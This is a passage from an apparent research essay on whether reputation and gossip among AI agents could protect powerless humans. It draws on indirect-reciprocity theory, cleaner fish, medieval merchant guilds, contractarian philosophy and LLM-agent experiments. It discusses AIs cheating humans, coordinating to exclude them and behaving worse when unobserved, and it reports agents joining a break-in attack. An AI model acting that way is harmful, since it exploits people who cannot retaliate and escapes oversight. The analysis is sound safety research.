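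The economist Robert Sugden had already proposed a remedy: excuse anyone who refuses to help a player in bad *standing*. C then keeps its good reputation, and the damage doesn't spread beyond A. Panchanathan and Boyd later found that when players make errors, standing can resist invasion by rival strategies but image scoring can't.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa then compared all 4,096 possible pairs of an assessment rule and a behavioural rule. An assessment rule labels a donor good or bad according to the donor's existing label, the recipient's label and whether the donor helped. That makes eight situations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules. A behavioural rule determines whether a donor helps in each of the four combinations of labels, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible behavioural rules. According to *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021), only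 eight pairs, known as the *leading eight*, make cooperation stable against every other way of behaving.

Under all eight norms, donors should help recipients in good standing. A donor in good standing should refuse a recipient in bad standing, and keeps its good standing when it does. If "helping" includes leaving someone's property alone, then an agent in good standing can take from a party in bad standing without harming its own reputation.

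### Why a public record makes helping pay

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of the game in which each agent alternates between giving and receiving, always with a new partner. Let *w* be the weight an agent puts on the next round, so if *w* is 0.9, a benefit next round counts for 90 percent of the same benefit now. Suppose donors help everyone in good standing, and an agent permanently loses its good standing if it refuses to help someone who has it.

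An agent that helps pays *c* now and receives *b* in the next round, which is worth *wb* to it today. The same exchange then repeats every two rounds. Adding up all the exchanges gives

(*wb* − *c*) / (1 − *w*²).

An agent that refuses saves *c*, but nobody helps it again, so it gets nothing from then on. Helping is therefore at least as good if *wb* ≥ *c*, or

*w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the agent must value the next round at least a third as much as the present one. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds almost the same condition for each of the leading eight in a limiting case of its own model.

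The result holds only if there is a public record, or at least if recipients truthfully announce what donors did to them. If only the donor and recipient know what happened, Zhu and colleagues prove that self-interested agents never help. They also never help if everyone knows when the game will end, because nobody has a reason to help in the last round, so nobody has a reason to help in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Even with a reliable record and no known end, everyone refusing to help is always another equilibrium.

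### Adding someone who only receives

Suppose some of the recipients are humans who never get a turn as donors. Several parts of the argument stop working for them.

Humans can't earn standing by giving. Under image scoring, the old man's score stays where it started because he never does anything that would change it. Under the leading eight, his standing depends on the label AIs first give him. If they label him good, he stays good because he is never in a position to refuse anyone, and an agent that cheats him gets a bad label. If they label him bad, agents can cheat him without harming their own reputations. An AI could recover from a bad label by helping someone, but he can't because he has no help to give.

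AIs might also not assess conduct toward him at all. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* proposes a simpler cure for contagion, in which observers update a donor's image only when the recipient's image is good. Whatever an agent does to anyone else leaves its reputation as it was. The rules compare as follows for a donor that starts in good standing:

| Rule | Refusing a good recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Helping a bad recipient |
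|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Counts against the donor | Counts against the donor | Counts in its favour |
| Simple standing (one of the leading eight) | Donor becomes bad | Donor stays good | Donor stays good |
| Consistent standing (another of the eight) | Donor becomes bad | Donor stays good | Donor becomes bad |
| Conditional assessment | Donor becomes bad | No assessment | No assessment |

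Image scoring is the crudest of these rules and works badly when there are errors, but it would be the safest for humans because every refusal to help counts against the donor, whoever was refused. Under consistent standing, an AI that helped a human in bad standing would lose its own good standing.

A bad label could also keep humans out of joint projects. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to groups whose members contribute to a common pot. Under the most robust norms they find for three players, a good player should contribute if both of the others are good and hold back if exactly one is bad. If AIs followed such a norm and labelled humans bad, two good AIs would hold back whenever the third player was a human.

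Humans also have no future help to withdraw. In the derivation above, the only penalty for a refusal is the loss of later help. A cheated AI is a future donor, so its help is part of what an offender stands to lose. But any penalty for cheating the old man has to come from AIs that he can't reward for imposing it.

The old man may also have no way to report what happened. Zhu and colleagues' experiments with LLM agents rely on gossip from recipients, who tell the whole community how donors behaved. But the old man never reads his statements, so he has nothing to report. If he did find out, he would still need a channel that AIs follow and a reason for them to believe him. They might discount his complaint because he has no reputation to lose if he lies. This is probably the easiest problem to fix, since a tamper-proof log of the agent's transactions would show the overcharging even if he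 never noticed it.

The last difficulty is that an observer may lose a useful partner by shunning the offender. This loss doesn't appear in the donation game, where a donor saves *c* by refusing an offender. In the earlier signalling example, though, an observer gained 5 from each trustworthy partner. If an agent cheats humans but deals fairly with AIs, every AI that boycotts it gives up 5, while any AI that ignores the boycott keeps the 5 and faces less competition for the agent's business. Some AIs will therefore tend to break the boycott unless other AIs punish them too.

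### What it would cost AIs to count humans

Suppose *b* is 3, *c* is 1, and a fifth of all encounters have a human as the recipient. When an AI helps another AI, the two of them gain 3 − 1 = 2 between them. When an AI helps a human, the AIs lose 1 and the human gains 3. If AIs follow a norm that counts humans, their average gain per encounter is therefore

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4.

If they help only one another, it is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

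| Average gain per encounter | Humans count | Humans don't count |
|---|---|---|
| To AIs | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| To humans | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Counting humans produces more in total, but the AIs don't receive the extra.

Both norms can be stable, and the theory gives no reason to expect one over the other. If humans count, an AI receives only 0.8 gifts on average for each turn it takes as a donor, because a fifth of the gifts go to humans. Helping everyone is then worthwhile if 0.8*wb* ≥ *c*, which means that *w* must be at least about 0.42 instead of a third. An agent that values the future that much won't refuse a human, because it would lose all the help it expects from other AIs. But if humans don't count, the same agent has no reason to help one, because no other AI will reward it.

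With these payoffs, a norm like this can protect humans only if they make up no more than two thirds of recipients. Above that share, AIs would get back less than they gave, so the norm would not last however much they valued future payoffs.

The inclusive norm may also be more fragile than its stability suggests. A norm is stable here if no single agent can gain by departing from it, but AIs that can negotiate might abandon it together. If they all agreed to stop counting humans, their gain would rise from 1.4 to 1.6 per encounter, unless they worried about which of them might be excluded next. On the other hand, AIs that developed under human institutions might start with the inclusive norm, and each would then have a reason to keep it until the others changed.

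### What the information would have to be worth

This calculation leaves out anything that AIs might learn about one another from how they treat humans. The gap between the norms is 0.2 per encounter. Only a fifth of encounters involve a human, so the gap is 1 per encounter with a human, which equals what an AI gives up by helping. The AIs would therefore do at least as well by counting humans if each encounter with a human gave them information worth at least 1 in total.

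That amount isn't unrealistic. In the signalling example with no selective agents, an observer gained an average of 1 per agent it met by accepting only those that were kind to humans. If the payoffs are in the same units, one observer using one encounter to decide about one stranger would close the gap. If half of the agents that deal fairly with peers are selective, the observer's gain falls to 0.4, and three observers would have to use each encounter. With a public record, three doesn't seem like many. But if AIs already have records of how agents treat their peers, and those records lead to the same decisions, learning how agents treat humans adds nothing, however many observers there are.

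The norm also tends to make the signal uninformative. If exploitative agents treat humans well for fear of losing standing, observers give up 0.2 per encounter for a test that everyone passes. The signal is most valuable when the norm is weak enough that some agents still mistreat humans, so adding the full value of the signal to the full protection of the norm would be a mistake.

### Cleaner fish and the clients that can't get away

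The cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus* is a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, called clients, but prefers the mucus that protects their skin. Most clients don't prey on fish, so they can't exploit a cleaner in return, which makes the relationship unusually one-sided.

In *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism* (2006), Bshary and Grutter tested whether client fish judge cleaner fish by how the cleaners treat others. They put a client in the middle of an aquarium, where it could watch one cleaner feeding peacefully from a model fish and another that mostly ignored its model. Clients spent significantly more than half their time near the cleaner they had seen cooperating.

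A second experiment tested whether this kind of observation changes how cleaners behave. Plates stood in for clients and carried fish flakes and prawn, which cleaners prefer to flakes. For half of the 24 cleaners, eating prawn from one plate made a second plate disappear as well, as if a waiting client had seen a bite and left. These cleaners ate only flakes from the first plate in a median of 7 of 20 trials, compared with 1.5 for the cleaners whose second plate stayed. So clients used what they saw, and cleaners learned to treat one client better when another could react.

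A client that avoids a cleaner it has seen bite is protecting itself, because it is about to be in the same position as the client it watched. An AI that watches another AI cheat an old man isn't about to be in his position in the same sense, so the cleaner example is less encouraging for the waiter rule than it seems.

Service also varies with what a client can do about a bite. Bshary and Noë, in *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics*, review the evidence, which comes largely from counting how often clients jolt when a cleaner's mouth touches them:

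| Client | What it can do to the cleaner | How the cleaner treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Predators | Eat it | Almost never bites them, and often massages them with its fins |
| Visitors with access to several cleaners | Go elsewhere | Serves them before residents, with some bites |
| Residents with access to one cleaner | Chase it | Makes them wait, but bites them no more than visitors of the same size |
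| Slow-swimming pufferfish | Very little | Bites them at almost every contact |

The residents can't switch to another cleaner, but they still get decent service because a cleaner is gentler with a resident that has chased it. The pufferfish can't escape quickly, and Bshary suspects that cleaners may simply be parasites to them. It would be useful to know whether visitors avoid a cleaner they have just seen biting a pufferfish. Pufferfish try to stay away from adult cleaners, so visitors may rarely see this happen.

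Some cleaners exploit observers who apply the waiter rule. *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* (Binning, Rey and colleagues, 2017) describes cleaners that massage small residents, which attracts bystanders, and then bite the bystanders. A client that takes the massage as a sign of good character gets hurt. The small resident still gets its massage, so the cleaner's motive may not matter to it.

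Client fish only react to what they have just seen, and AIs could do much more. Still, the fish suggest that eavesdropping protects the weak mostly when the observer expects to be treated the same way.

### The merchants of Bruges

Medieval merchants were in a position closer to the one humans might face, because foreign rulers could rob them and they usually had no army to protect them. They could stop trading there, but Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in 1994 that this defence was too weak when each merchant acted alone, and that merchant guilds arose partly to organise boycotts. Greif restated the argument in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

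Their point depends on how much trade the last merchant adds. Suppose twenty merchants bring a city trade worth 100 a year, and nineteen would bring 99.75, because the town is already well supplied. The city collects 10 percent in tax and spends 5 percent on protecting the merchants, so it makes 5 a year. If it stops protecting one of them, it saves 0.25. If only he stays away afterwards, it loses about 0.0125 a year. Even if the city values all its future years together at nine times the present one, that loss totals about 0.11, which is less than the 0.25 saved, so cheating him is profitable. If all twenty stay away, the loss at the same valuation is 45.

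A ruler could be quite trustworthy toward most merchants while cheating a few, which made the others less willing to help the victims. During a boycott, fewer merchants traded with the ruler, so each one who did was worth more to the ruler and could expect to be treated well. An AI would face a similar temptation to keep dealing with a partner that had cheated only humans.

German merchants in Bruges suffered repeated abuse. In 1280 they and most of the other foreign traders moved their business to Aardenburg, and after two years of negotiation Bruges made a new agreement. It then ignored the agreement with the Germans but respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards, who were better organised. The German association could discipline only merchants who were in Bruges, so it couldn't stop others from coming to trade during a boycott. The Italians and Spaniards had joined the 1280 move,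 but apparently did not protect the Germans once Bruges had learned to tell the groups apart.

The Germans rescued themselves by organising. In 1284 a group of German towns imposed an embargo on Norway, and when Bremen refused to join, the others shut its merchants out of all the German trading offices abroad. By 1307 the towns could maintain a boycott of Bruges on their own, and two years later they won. When they imposed another in 1358, Bruges offered Cologne special privileges, but Cologne refused them, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

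Historians and economists dispute parts of this account. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, show that how weak individual merchants are depends on how much a city saves by not protecting them. Under another plausible assumption about costs, each merchant's own refusal to return could have been enough. But the original conclusion holds if the ruler gains by seizing goods instead of saving on protection, and seizure is closer to what people fear from AIs. They also mention Dessi and Ogilvie's rival view that guilds colluded with rulers to restrict trade and share the profits at everyone else's expense. If that view is right, the guilds are more like AIs dividing up the world among themselves than like anyone protecting the weak.

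Von der Fehr and Harbord also argue that guilds didn't need to coerce their members if they demanded compensation from the ruler, because each merchant then had enough reason of his own to join the boycott. AIs could similarly refuse to deal with an agent that had cheated a human until it repaid the money. An observer would then give up less by shunning the agent, since it would lose its partner only for a while. But somebody would still have to want the human compensated, whereas the merchants were demanding compensation for themselves.

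The guilds worked for people who were weak individually but strong as a group. A single merchant's trade was worth almost nothing to Bruges, but the trade of all the German towns was worth a great deal. Humans have this collective strength now because they own the computers and pay for the work. If AIs no longer needed anything from humans, a human boycott would put no pressure on them.

### Hume's creatures

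David Hume described this situation in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to ever "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. He saw justice as an arrangement that people keep up because it is useful to them, and he thought it required some degree of equality. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see the people they called Indians as such creatures, and had thrown off the restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in dealing with them.

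Some contractarians, including David Gauthier in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), hold that moral rules are those that self-interested people would agree to for mutual benefit. This view is attractive because it gives people a reason to behave well even if they care nothing for one another, and humans would want an indifferent AI to have such a reason. But Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". An AI that reasoned as he did could keep every agreement with its peers and still conclude that it owed humans nothing.

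Others in the contract tradition try to include some of the weak. Peter Carruthers argued in *The Animals Issue* (1992) that the parties would give rights to all human beings, because no sharp line separates people who can reason well enough to take part in an agreement from those who can't, and trying to draw one would invite abuse. This argument helps less here, since AIs could probably distinguish themselves from humans easily.

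People can also bargain for those they love, as parents do for infants, and this may matter more. If some AIs cared about humans and had something to trade, they could refuse, on humans' behalf, to deal with agents that mistreated humans. Indifferent AIs would then have a reason to treat humans well, as long as the trade they would lose was worth more than what they could take. This doesn't require most AIs to care about humans, but someone must have built a fair number that do.

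Martha Nussbaum rejects the whole approach in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She thinks social contract theories confuse who makes the rules with whom the rules are for. People who can't bargain, such as those with severe cognitive disabilities, can still have lives that go well or badly, and she thinks justice has to cover them directly. Nussbaum may well be right about what the strong owe the weak, but self-interested AIs could agree with her and still prefer 1.6 to 1.4.

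### Reputation and law

Reputation may not work very well without courts behind it, even between AIs. In Daniel Filan's 2025 interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib discusses his and Simon Goldstein's proposal to let capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that AIs would gain more by trading with humans than by attacking them. Filan asked whether reputation couldn't already do much of this. Going to court often costs more than the purchase is worth, but a customer can always complain in public.

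Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot, but he thinks it builds on law. Communities that manage without law tend to be small and close-knit, with the same people repeatedly making small deals. Someone who pays an unfamiliar seller $6,000 for a home battery relies partly on the seller's ratings and partly on being able to sue. A registry of 170,000 agents, like the one Xiong and colleagues studied, is far from close-knit. Reputation among AIs could therefore be much weaker than in the models above, where everyone sees a reliable record.

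Law could also protect humans where reputation doesn't. A court can hear a complaint and impose a penalty even if the victim has no future business to offer. If AIs relied on human courts to settle disputes with one another, they would have some reason to keep those courts working. But they might prefer to set up their own courts, and humans would need the right to bring cases there too.

Salib doesn't think a contract forbidding AIs to destroy humanity would work, because no court would be left to enforce it. His proposal relies on small trades that both sides want to continue, so humans must keep having something to sell. He argues that they might, even if AIs become better at everything, because an AI could still gain by paying humans to do routine work while it did something more valuable. Filan objected that the wages might be too low to live on, or that explaining a task to a human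 might take an AI more effort than doing it. Salib agreed that both were possible. In either case, humans would have the right to sue but very little to trade, so the AIs would need some other reason to obey the court.

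## How today's AI agents judge one another

An AI agent that cheats a human can lose the trust of other AIs only if they find out, care about its record, and count harm to a human against it. Researchers can now test these conditions by having LLM agents play the games that reputation theorists have studied on paper. The experiments provide fairly good evidence about whether agents respond to one another's records, but mostly indirect evidence about whether they count harm to humans.

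### Gossip among selfish agents

Zhu and colleagues also had LLM agents running on eight different models play their version of the donation game, in which agents take turns as donor and recipient. No pair met twice, so no agent could return a favour or retaliate for a refusal. They prompted every agent to maximise its own long-term payoff.

In one version, only the donor and the recipient knew what the donor had done. In the other, called ALIGN, the recipient also posted a message about the donor to the whole group, in one of five tones from approving to critical. The table gives the share of rounds in which donors helped when the game had no fixed end. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, while chat models answer more directly.

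| Model | Kind | Helped without gossip | Helped with gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4o Mini* | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| *DeepSeek-V3.1*, not reasoning | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| *Llama 4 Maverick* | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| *DeepSeek-V3.1*, reasoning | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| *o4-mini* | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| *Kimi-K2* | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| *Qwen3-235B* | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

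Each figure averages only five runs, and the results behind the lowest figures with gossip varied a lot between runs. Still, six of the eight models never helped without gossip, and all eight helped most of the time with it.

The agents also seemed to understand why gossip mattered. If they knew in advance when the game would end, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even when agents could gossip, as the theory predicts. Some chat models kept helping anyway. The reasoning models helped less when Zhu and colleagues reduced the value of future rounds. Agents that helped would often mention in their private notes that a good reputation would bring them help later.

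A capable agent that cares only about its own payoff can treat others well for the sake of its reputation and stop when that no longer helps its reputation. The old man who never reads his statements is in the same position as a recipient in the version without gossip, where all four reasoning models refused to help every time. Every recipient in ALIGN would be a donor in the next round, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would shun a donor because of a complaint from someone who could never help them.

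The agents did shun those that wronged their own group. Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help and never posted anything. As the others dealt with it and complained about it, they helped it less and less. In another test, two agents refused to help anyone, praised each other and made false accusations against the rest. With most models, the honest agents still ended up with more than the liars, because they compared the messages with their own experience and ignored the ones that didn't match.

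That defence against liars could hurt an honest human. Suppose a selective agent cheats humans but has always been fair to its peers. Any peer that checks a human's complaint against its own experience will find a mismatch, and the more it has dealt with the agent, the less likely it is to believe the human.

The wording of the gossip mattered too. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0 and didn't tell the agents which number meant approval, cooperation dropped sharply. Even when the agents knew what the numbers meant, several models did worse than with full messages. An agent that explains what happened and why it was wrong can apparently help the others agree on what counts as an offence. This is mildly encouraging for humans, because AIs with no settled view on cheating humans might be open to persuasion.

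### A partner's record and an audience

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) separated how much agents respond to a partner's record from how much they respond to being watched, two effects that ALIGN combines. It tested five small models, three of them reasoning models, on a one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

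Before choosing, the model saw its opponent's public score, which ranged from −5 to 5. The score rose by one each time the opponent cooperated and fell by one each time it defected. The reasoning models cooperated with high-scoring opponents 53 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones, and the other two models did so 37 percentage points more often. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the opponent does, so a model maximizing only its own payoff would have ignored the score. These models seem to have learned a habit of treating others as their records deserve.

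Being watched had a much smaller effect. The researchers told the model in half the trials that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half that its choice would be anonymous. Being watched raised cooperation by 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 points in the others. When their choices were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against opponents with a perfect score than against those one point below it. Jung and colleagues suspect that the models were exploiting the most trustworthy partners when it wouldn't hurt their own reputations.

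An audience had only a small effect here, whereas gossip in ALIGN took some models from never helping to nearly always helping. The agents in ALIGN played many rounds and could benefit from a good reputation, but each of these trials lasted one round, so the model had nothing further to gain. The small effect is therefore weak evidence that reputation couldn't restrain an AI with a long future.

The score in this experiment didn't distinguish between human and AI victims. An opponent with a score of −5 might have defected against five humans or five AIs, and the models had only the number to respond to. If a public registry combined harm to humans and harm to AIs in the same score, today's agents might avoid those who harm humans without considering whether humans matter, because the registry's designers would have decided that for them. This would protect humans only until agents could look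 up the individual entries and found that they did better by ignoring some.

Agents don't always act on a record even when they believe it. In *Social Priors*, the researchers showed their models ten past exchanges in which the other player had returned generous amounts. The model trained on stories of exploitative users sent $7.30 of its $10 if the other player was simply a person, but only $3.70 if that person used AI assistants. It sent the lower amount even though it expected to get about $15 back from the assistant user if it sent the full $10. A model trained on stories of helpful users sent about $8.60 to either kind of player. The models still differed substantially when the record was marked as verified by the platform.

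A good record therefore earned more or less trust depending on whose it was. The effect of a bad record might also depend on whose it is, so an AI prejudiced in favour of other AIs could know that one of them had cheated humans and still choose to deal with it.

The records in *Social Priors* do describe how someone treated people at their mercy, since a sender in the trust game can't do anything after handing over the money. But the model reading the record was about to become a sender too, so the record also indicated how it might be treated itself. It was in a similar position to fish that avoid a cleaner fish after seeing it bite another client.

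### When the victim has a bad name

Under some rules theorists have studied, harming a party in bad standing doesn't count against an agent. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, tested which rules language models apply. They gave 21 models 43,200 prompts in which one person either helped another, for instance with money or food, or refused to. Each prompt included the model's earlier opinion of the recipient, good or bad, and the model had to say whether the first person was good or bad.

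All the models except *Llama 2 7B*, which is old and small, agreed that helping a good recipient was good and refusing to help one was bad. Most also approved of helping a bad recipient, but they disagreed about whether refusing was acceptable. Within most model families, newer and larger versions were more likely to excuse the refusal.

Pires and colleagues then simulated populations in which everyone used the same rule and knew everyone's reputation:

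| Rule | Refusing a bad recipient | Helping a bad recipient | Cooperation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Bad | Good | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Stern judging produced the most cooperation, but it would be terrible for any humans that AIs put in bad standing, because an agent would be praised for refusing to help them and blamed for helping them. Only one of the 21 models, Llama 3.3 70B, came close to using stern judging.

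The ranking changed when members of the population formed private opinions and could disagree about who was good. Cooperation under the *Llama 3.3 70B* rule fell almost to zero, while the rule of a model close to image scoring still produced a moderate amount. A reliable public record would expose agents that cheat humans, but it is also the setting in which AIs would gain most from adopting stern judging. Humans would benefit from the record only if AIs already regarded them as good.

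Everyone in these prompts was a person, so the models seem to take human victims into account when the wrongdoer is also human. That may be because they learned the rules from human writing about human conduct. The prompts did not test whether the models would judge an AI the same way for wronging a human, or whether they would refuse to do business with it.

Wei and colleagues asked a similar question about groups. They had *GPT-5* and *Gemini 2.5 Pro* judge players in a three-player game who contributed to a common pot or held back. They varied whether the player had a good or bad reputation and how many of the other two players had good reputations, and ran each combination 50 times. They called the two actions X and Y so that words like "cooperate" wouldn't influence the answers.

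When given only the rules and the reputations, both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back, whoever the other players were. This is close to image scoring, the safest of these rules for humans. When Wei and colleagues explained what theorists have found to be stable, or said the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riders, the models were more willing to excuse holding back from players with bad reputations. The change was largest when both of the other players had bad reputations.

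Pires and colleagues got the opposite result from a similar instruction. When they asked several models to remember that their judgements would affect other people's choices and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all the models moved toward image scoring. The difference may come from the wording, since one of Wei and colleagues' prompts mentioned free riding and suggested that holding back is sometimes acceptable. If a sentence or two can move a model's rule in either direction, the present rules are not a reliable way to protect humans later. An AI that thought carefully about the purpose of reputation might well reach the theorists' conclusion and excuse harm to anyone in bad standing.

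### Do agents take their own side?

An AI observer might also discount harm to humans because it sees them as outsiders. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, tested whether agents favour their own group. Each simulation had 20 agents running on one of six small models. Half the agents belonged to a group called Kappa and half to one called Tilon, both meaningless names. Over 500 turns, agents met at random and chose whether to compliment each other, cooperate, offer an alliance, gossip, criticise or do nothing in particular.

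Agents of all six models favoured their own group when the labels were visible, but treated both groups alike when the labels were hidden. Those running on *Llama 3.1*, for example, complimented members of their own group about 12 percentage points more often than outsiders. The agents weren't more hostile overall, and they didn't criticise or gossip more. Outsiders mostly got fewer kind acts, so someone who counted each type of act without checking who received it could have missed the favouritism. Showing an agent only its own label and its partner's was enough to produce it.

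Both groups in the study consisted of AIs, so it doesn't support the conclusion that AIs will side with AIs against humans. Nobody knows whether "human" and "AI" would have the same effect as "Kappa" and "Tilon". Trust in the simulation was also a number that rose or fell by a fixed amount after each act. Hearing gossip about a third party, for example, automatically lowered an agent's trust in that party by 0.05. The models chose how to act toward others but never decided how much to hold a reported offence against someone, which is the decision that matters here.

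Wang and colleagues came closer with their experiment on dividing points, in which agents running on *GPT-4o mini* favoured their own group over other AIs but not over humans. The agents chose among 13 ways of dividing the points, with the even split at option 7. In the version where favouritism had the smallest downside, their average choice was 2.8 when the outsider was an AI. That is close to option 3, which gave a member of the agent's own group 11 points and took 10 from the outsider, while the even split took 2 from each. When the outsider was human, the average was 6.95, almost exactly even.

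If observers thought about victims the way these agents thought about recipients, harm to a human would count at least as much as harm to an unfamiliar AI. But an agent might divide points evenly with humans because its developer trained it to be fair to them, and still see no reason to turn down a profitable partner that treats humans unfairly.

Other experiments also found no general loyalty among AIs. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, found that the three models they tested did not necessarily trust fellow models more than other users. Yan and colleagues gave the players in the trust game different personas and found that *GPT-4.1*'s expectations about returns varied with the persona. A simple model of stereotypes, based on how warm and how competent each persona seemed, predicted the differences well. An AI known to cheat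 old men would presumably seem less warm, which could reduce other AIs' trust in it. But it might seem just as competent, and that might be enough for an AI choosing a partner only to get a job done.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that many of the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in had joined their peers in attacking the company. The agents had similar aims, so this is weak evidence about how AIs choose partners. To study that, researchers would need to offer an agent several possible partners with different records and see which it picked.

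### A taste for AI writing

One well-documented way AIs favour other AIs is by preferring their writing. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model. They warn that AI assistants making such choices could implicitly favour AI agents, and people who use AI, over everyone else.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data, which cover 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries. The AI judges chose *GPT-4*'s product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model, while human judges chose them 36 percent of the time. The order of the descriptions sometimes swayed the judges, but the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

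Żatuchin mainly tested whether models prefer their own writing to that of other models, and found no sign that they do. On average, a model favoured its own text by about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. A real preference of 5 points would very probably have shown up. The models apparently prefer the same style, which is different from recognising an ally.

Even so, this preference could matter to a human with a complaint. Suppose the old man writes that an agent has overcharged him, and the agent replies with a polished explanation of its fees. An AI observer that prefers AI prose might find the agent's account more convincing simply because of how it is written. Nobody seems to have tested this with complaints. The old man could protect himself by asking another AI to write his complaint, but he would then depend on that AI as well.

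### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to vary whether an AI's misconduct harms a human, another AI or nobody, and then measure how much an AI observer trusts the offender. The experiment would be fairly easy to run. It could follow the design Jordan and colleagues used with people, in which an actor first deals with someone who has no power and then plays the trust game with an observer.

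In the first stage, an AI actor would look after $30 and decide how much of it to keep for itself. The money would belong to a human, to another AI or to nobody. For the human and the AI, the researchers would also vary power. In half the cases the owner could see what the actor had taken and fine it, and in the other half the owner could do nothing. The actor would know which case it was in. Counting the money that belongs to nobody, this makes five conditions:

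| Owner of the money | Owner can fine the actor | Owner can do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | Yes |
| Another AI | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody | Not applicable | Yes |

The case without an owner measures greed, because an observer might avoid an actor that takes everything it can, even if nobody gets hurt. If the actor loses no more trust by taking a human's money than by taking money that nobody owns, the observer hasn't counted the human as a victim.

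In the second stage, an observer running on a different model would see the actor's record and decide how much of $10 to pass to it. This amount would measure how much the observer trusted the actor. The amount would then be tripled, and the actor would decide how much to return, which would measure how much trust it deserved. The researchers could compare how observers react to different victims by showing them invented records that were identical apart from the victim. They would need real records of actors that had made their own choices to find out how much trust those actors deserved.

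MIRI's comparison with a farmer who takes eggs from his hens implies that observers would trust an agent less for taking money from a powerless AI, but not for taking it from a powerless human. If observers care about the owner's weakness instead, they would trust the agent less in both cases. Taking money from someone who can impose a fine might suggest recklessness more than a habit of exploiting the weak.

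An observer playing the sender in an ordinary trust game is powerless too, so even a purely selfish one would have a good reason to care how the actor treats the powerless. The researchers should therefore add a version in which the observer can fine an actor that returns too little, which would be closer to the situation of two AIs of similar strength. If the observer cared how the actor treated the human only when the observer couldn't protect itself, the waiter rule would do little for humans among AIs that were confident of their own power.

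The amount of money an observer passes to an actor is a better measure of trust than asking the observer whether it trusts the actor. Buyl and colleagues had copies of the same model chat with each other, then measured trust with a questionnaire, an investment game and a test of how easily one copy could persuade the other. The questionnaire answers had either little correlation or a strongly negative correlation with the other measures. Researchers who measure the amount passed should also record how much the observer expects to get back.

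The researchers would also need many different models, because they may learn little about how actors differ from a thousand runs of one model. Żatuchin calculated how large a study must be to detect a 5-point preference for a model's own writing. With five models, raising the number of trials per pairing from 200 to 3,000 increased the chance of detecting it from 66 to 85 percent. Eight models with 200 trials per pairing did just as well. The exact numbers wouldn't carry over to the trust experiment, but it would probably also gain more from extra models than from extra trials.

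A useful experiment would test the same models before and after their developers train them to be considerate toward people. If the models punish harm to humans only after that training, the result would show what developers can teach AIs, but it would give little reason to think that AIs indifferent to people would do the same. It would also help to involve real people with real money at stake, because a model that thinks the human is imaginary would think no one was harmed.

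The two measures together could produce four results, comparing actors that took a powerless human's money with actors that didn't:

| | Observers pass less to offenders | Observers pass offenders just as much |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders return less | Observers are right to use the record | Observers are missing useful evidence |
| Offenders return just as much | Observers are punishing offenders for something that doesn't affect them | The record is irrelevant to peers, and observers treat it that way |

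If offenders return less and observers haven't noticed, the observers could learn to use the record. Suppose actors that treated the human fairly return 40 percent of the $30, and offenders return 30 percent. An observer that passes the full $10 then gets back $12 from a fair actor but only $9 from an offender. An observer that learned to keep its money when it met an offender would save a dollar each time, so AIs might start using the waiter rule even if they had never heard of it.

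If observers avoid offenders that return just as much as anyone else, humans get some protection, but the observers lose money each time they turn one away ($2 at a return of 40 percent). AIs that cared about humans might accept that loss, but indifferent ones would have a reason to stop avoiding offenders once they noticed it.

The same experiment could test whether the prospect of being judged by another AI changes how actors behave. Half the actors would learn before the first stage that a possible partner would see what they did, and the other half that nobody would. The difference in how much the two groups took from the powerless human would show how far that prospect protects him.

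## The argument that an AI would fear being mistreated next

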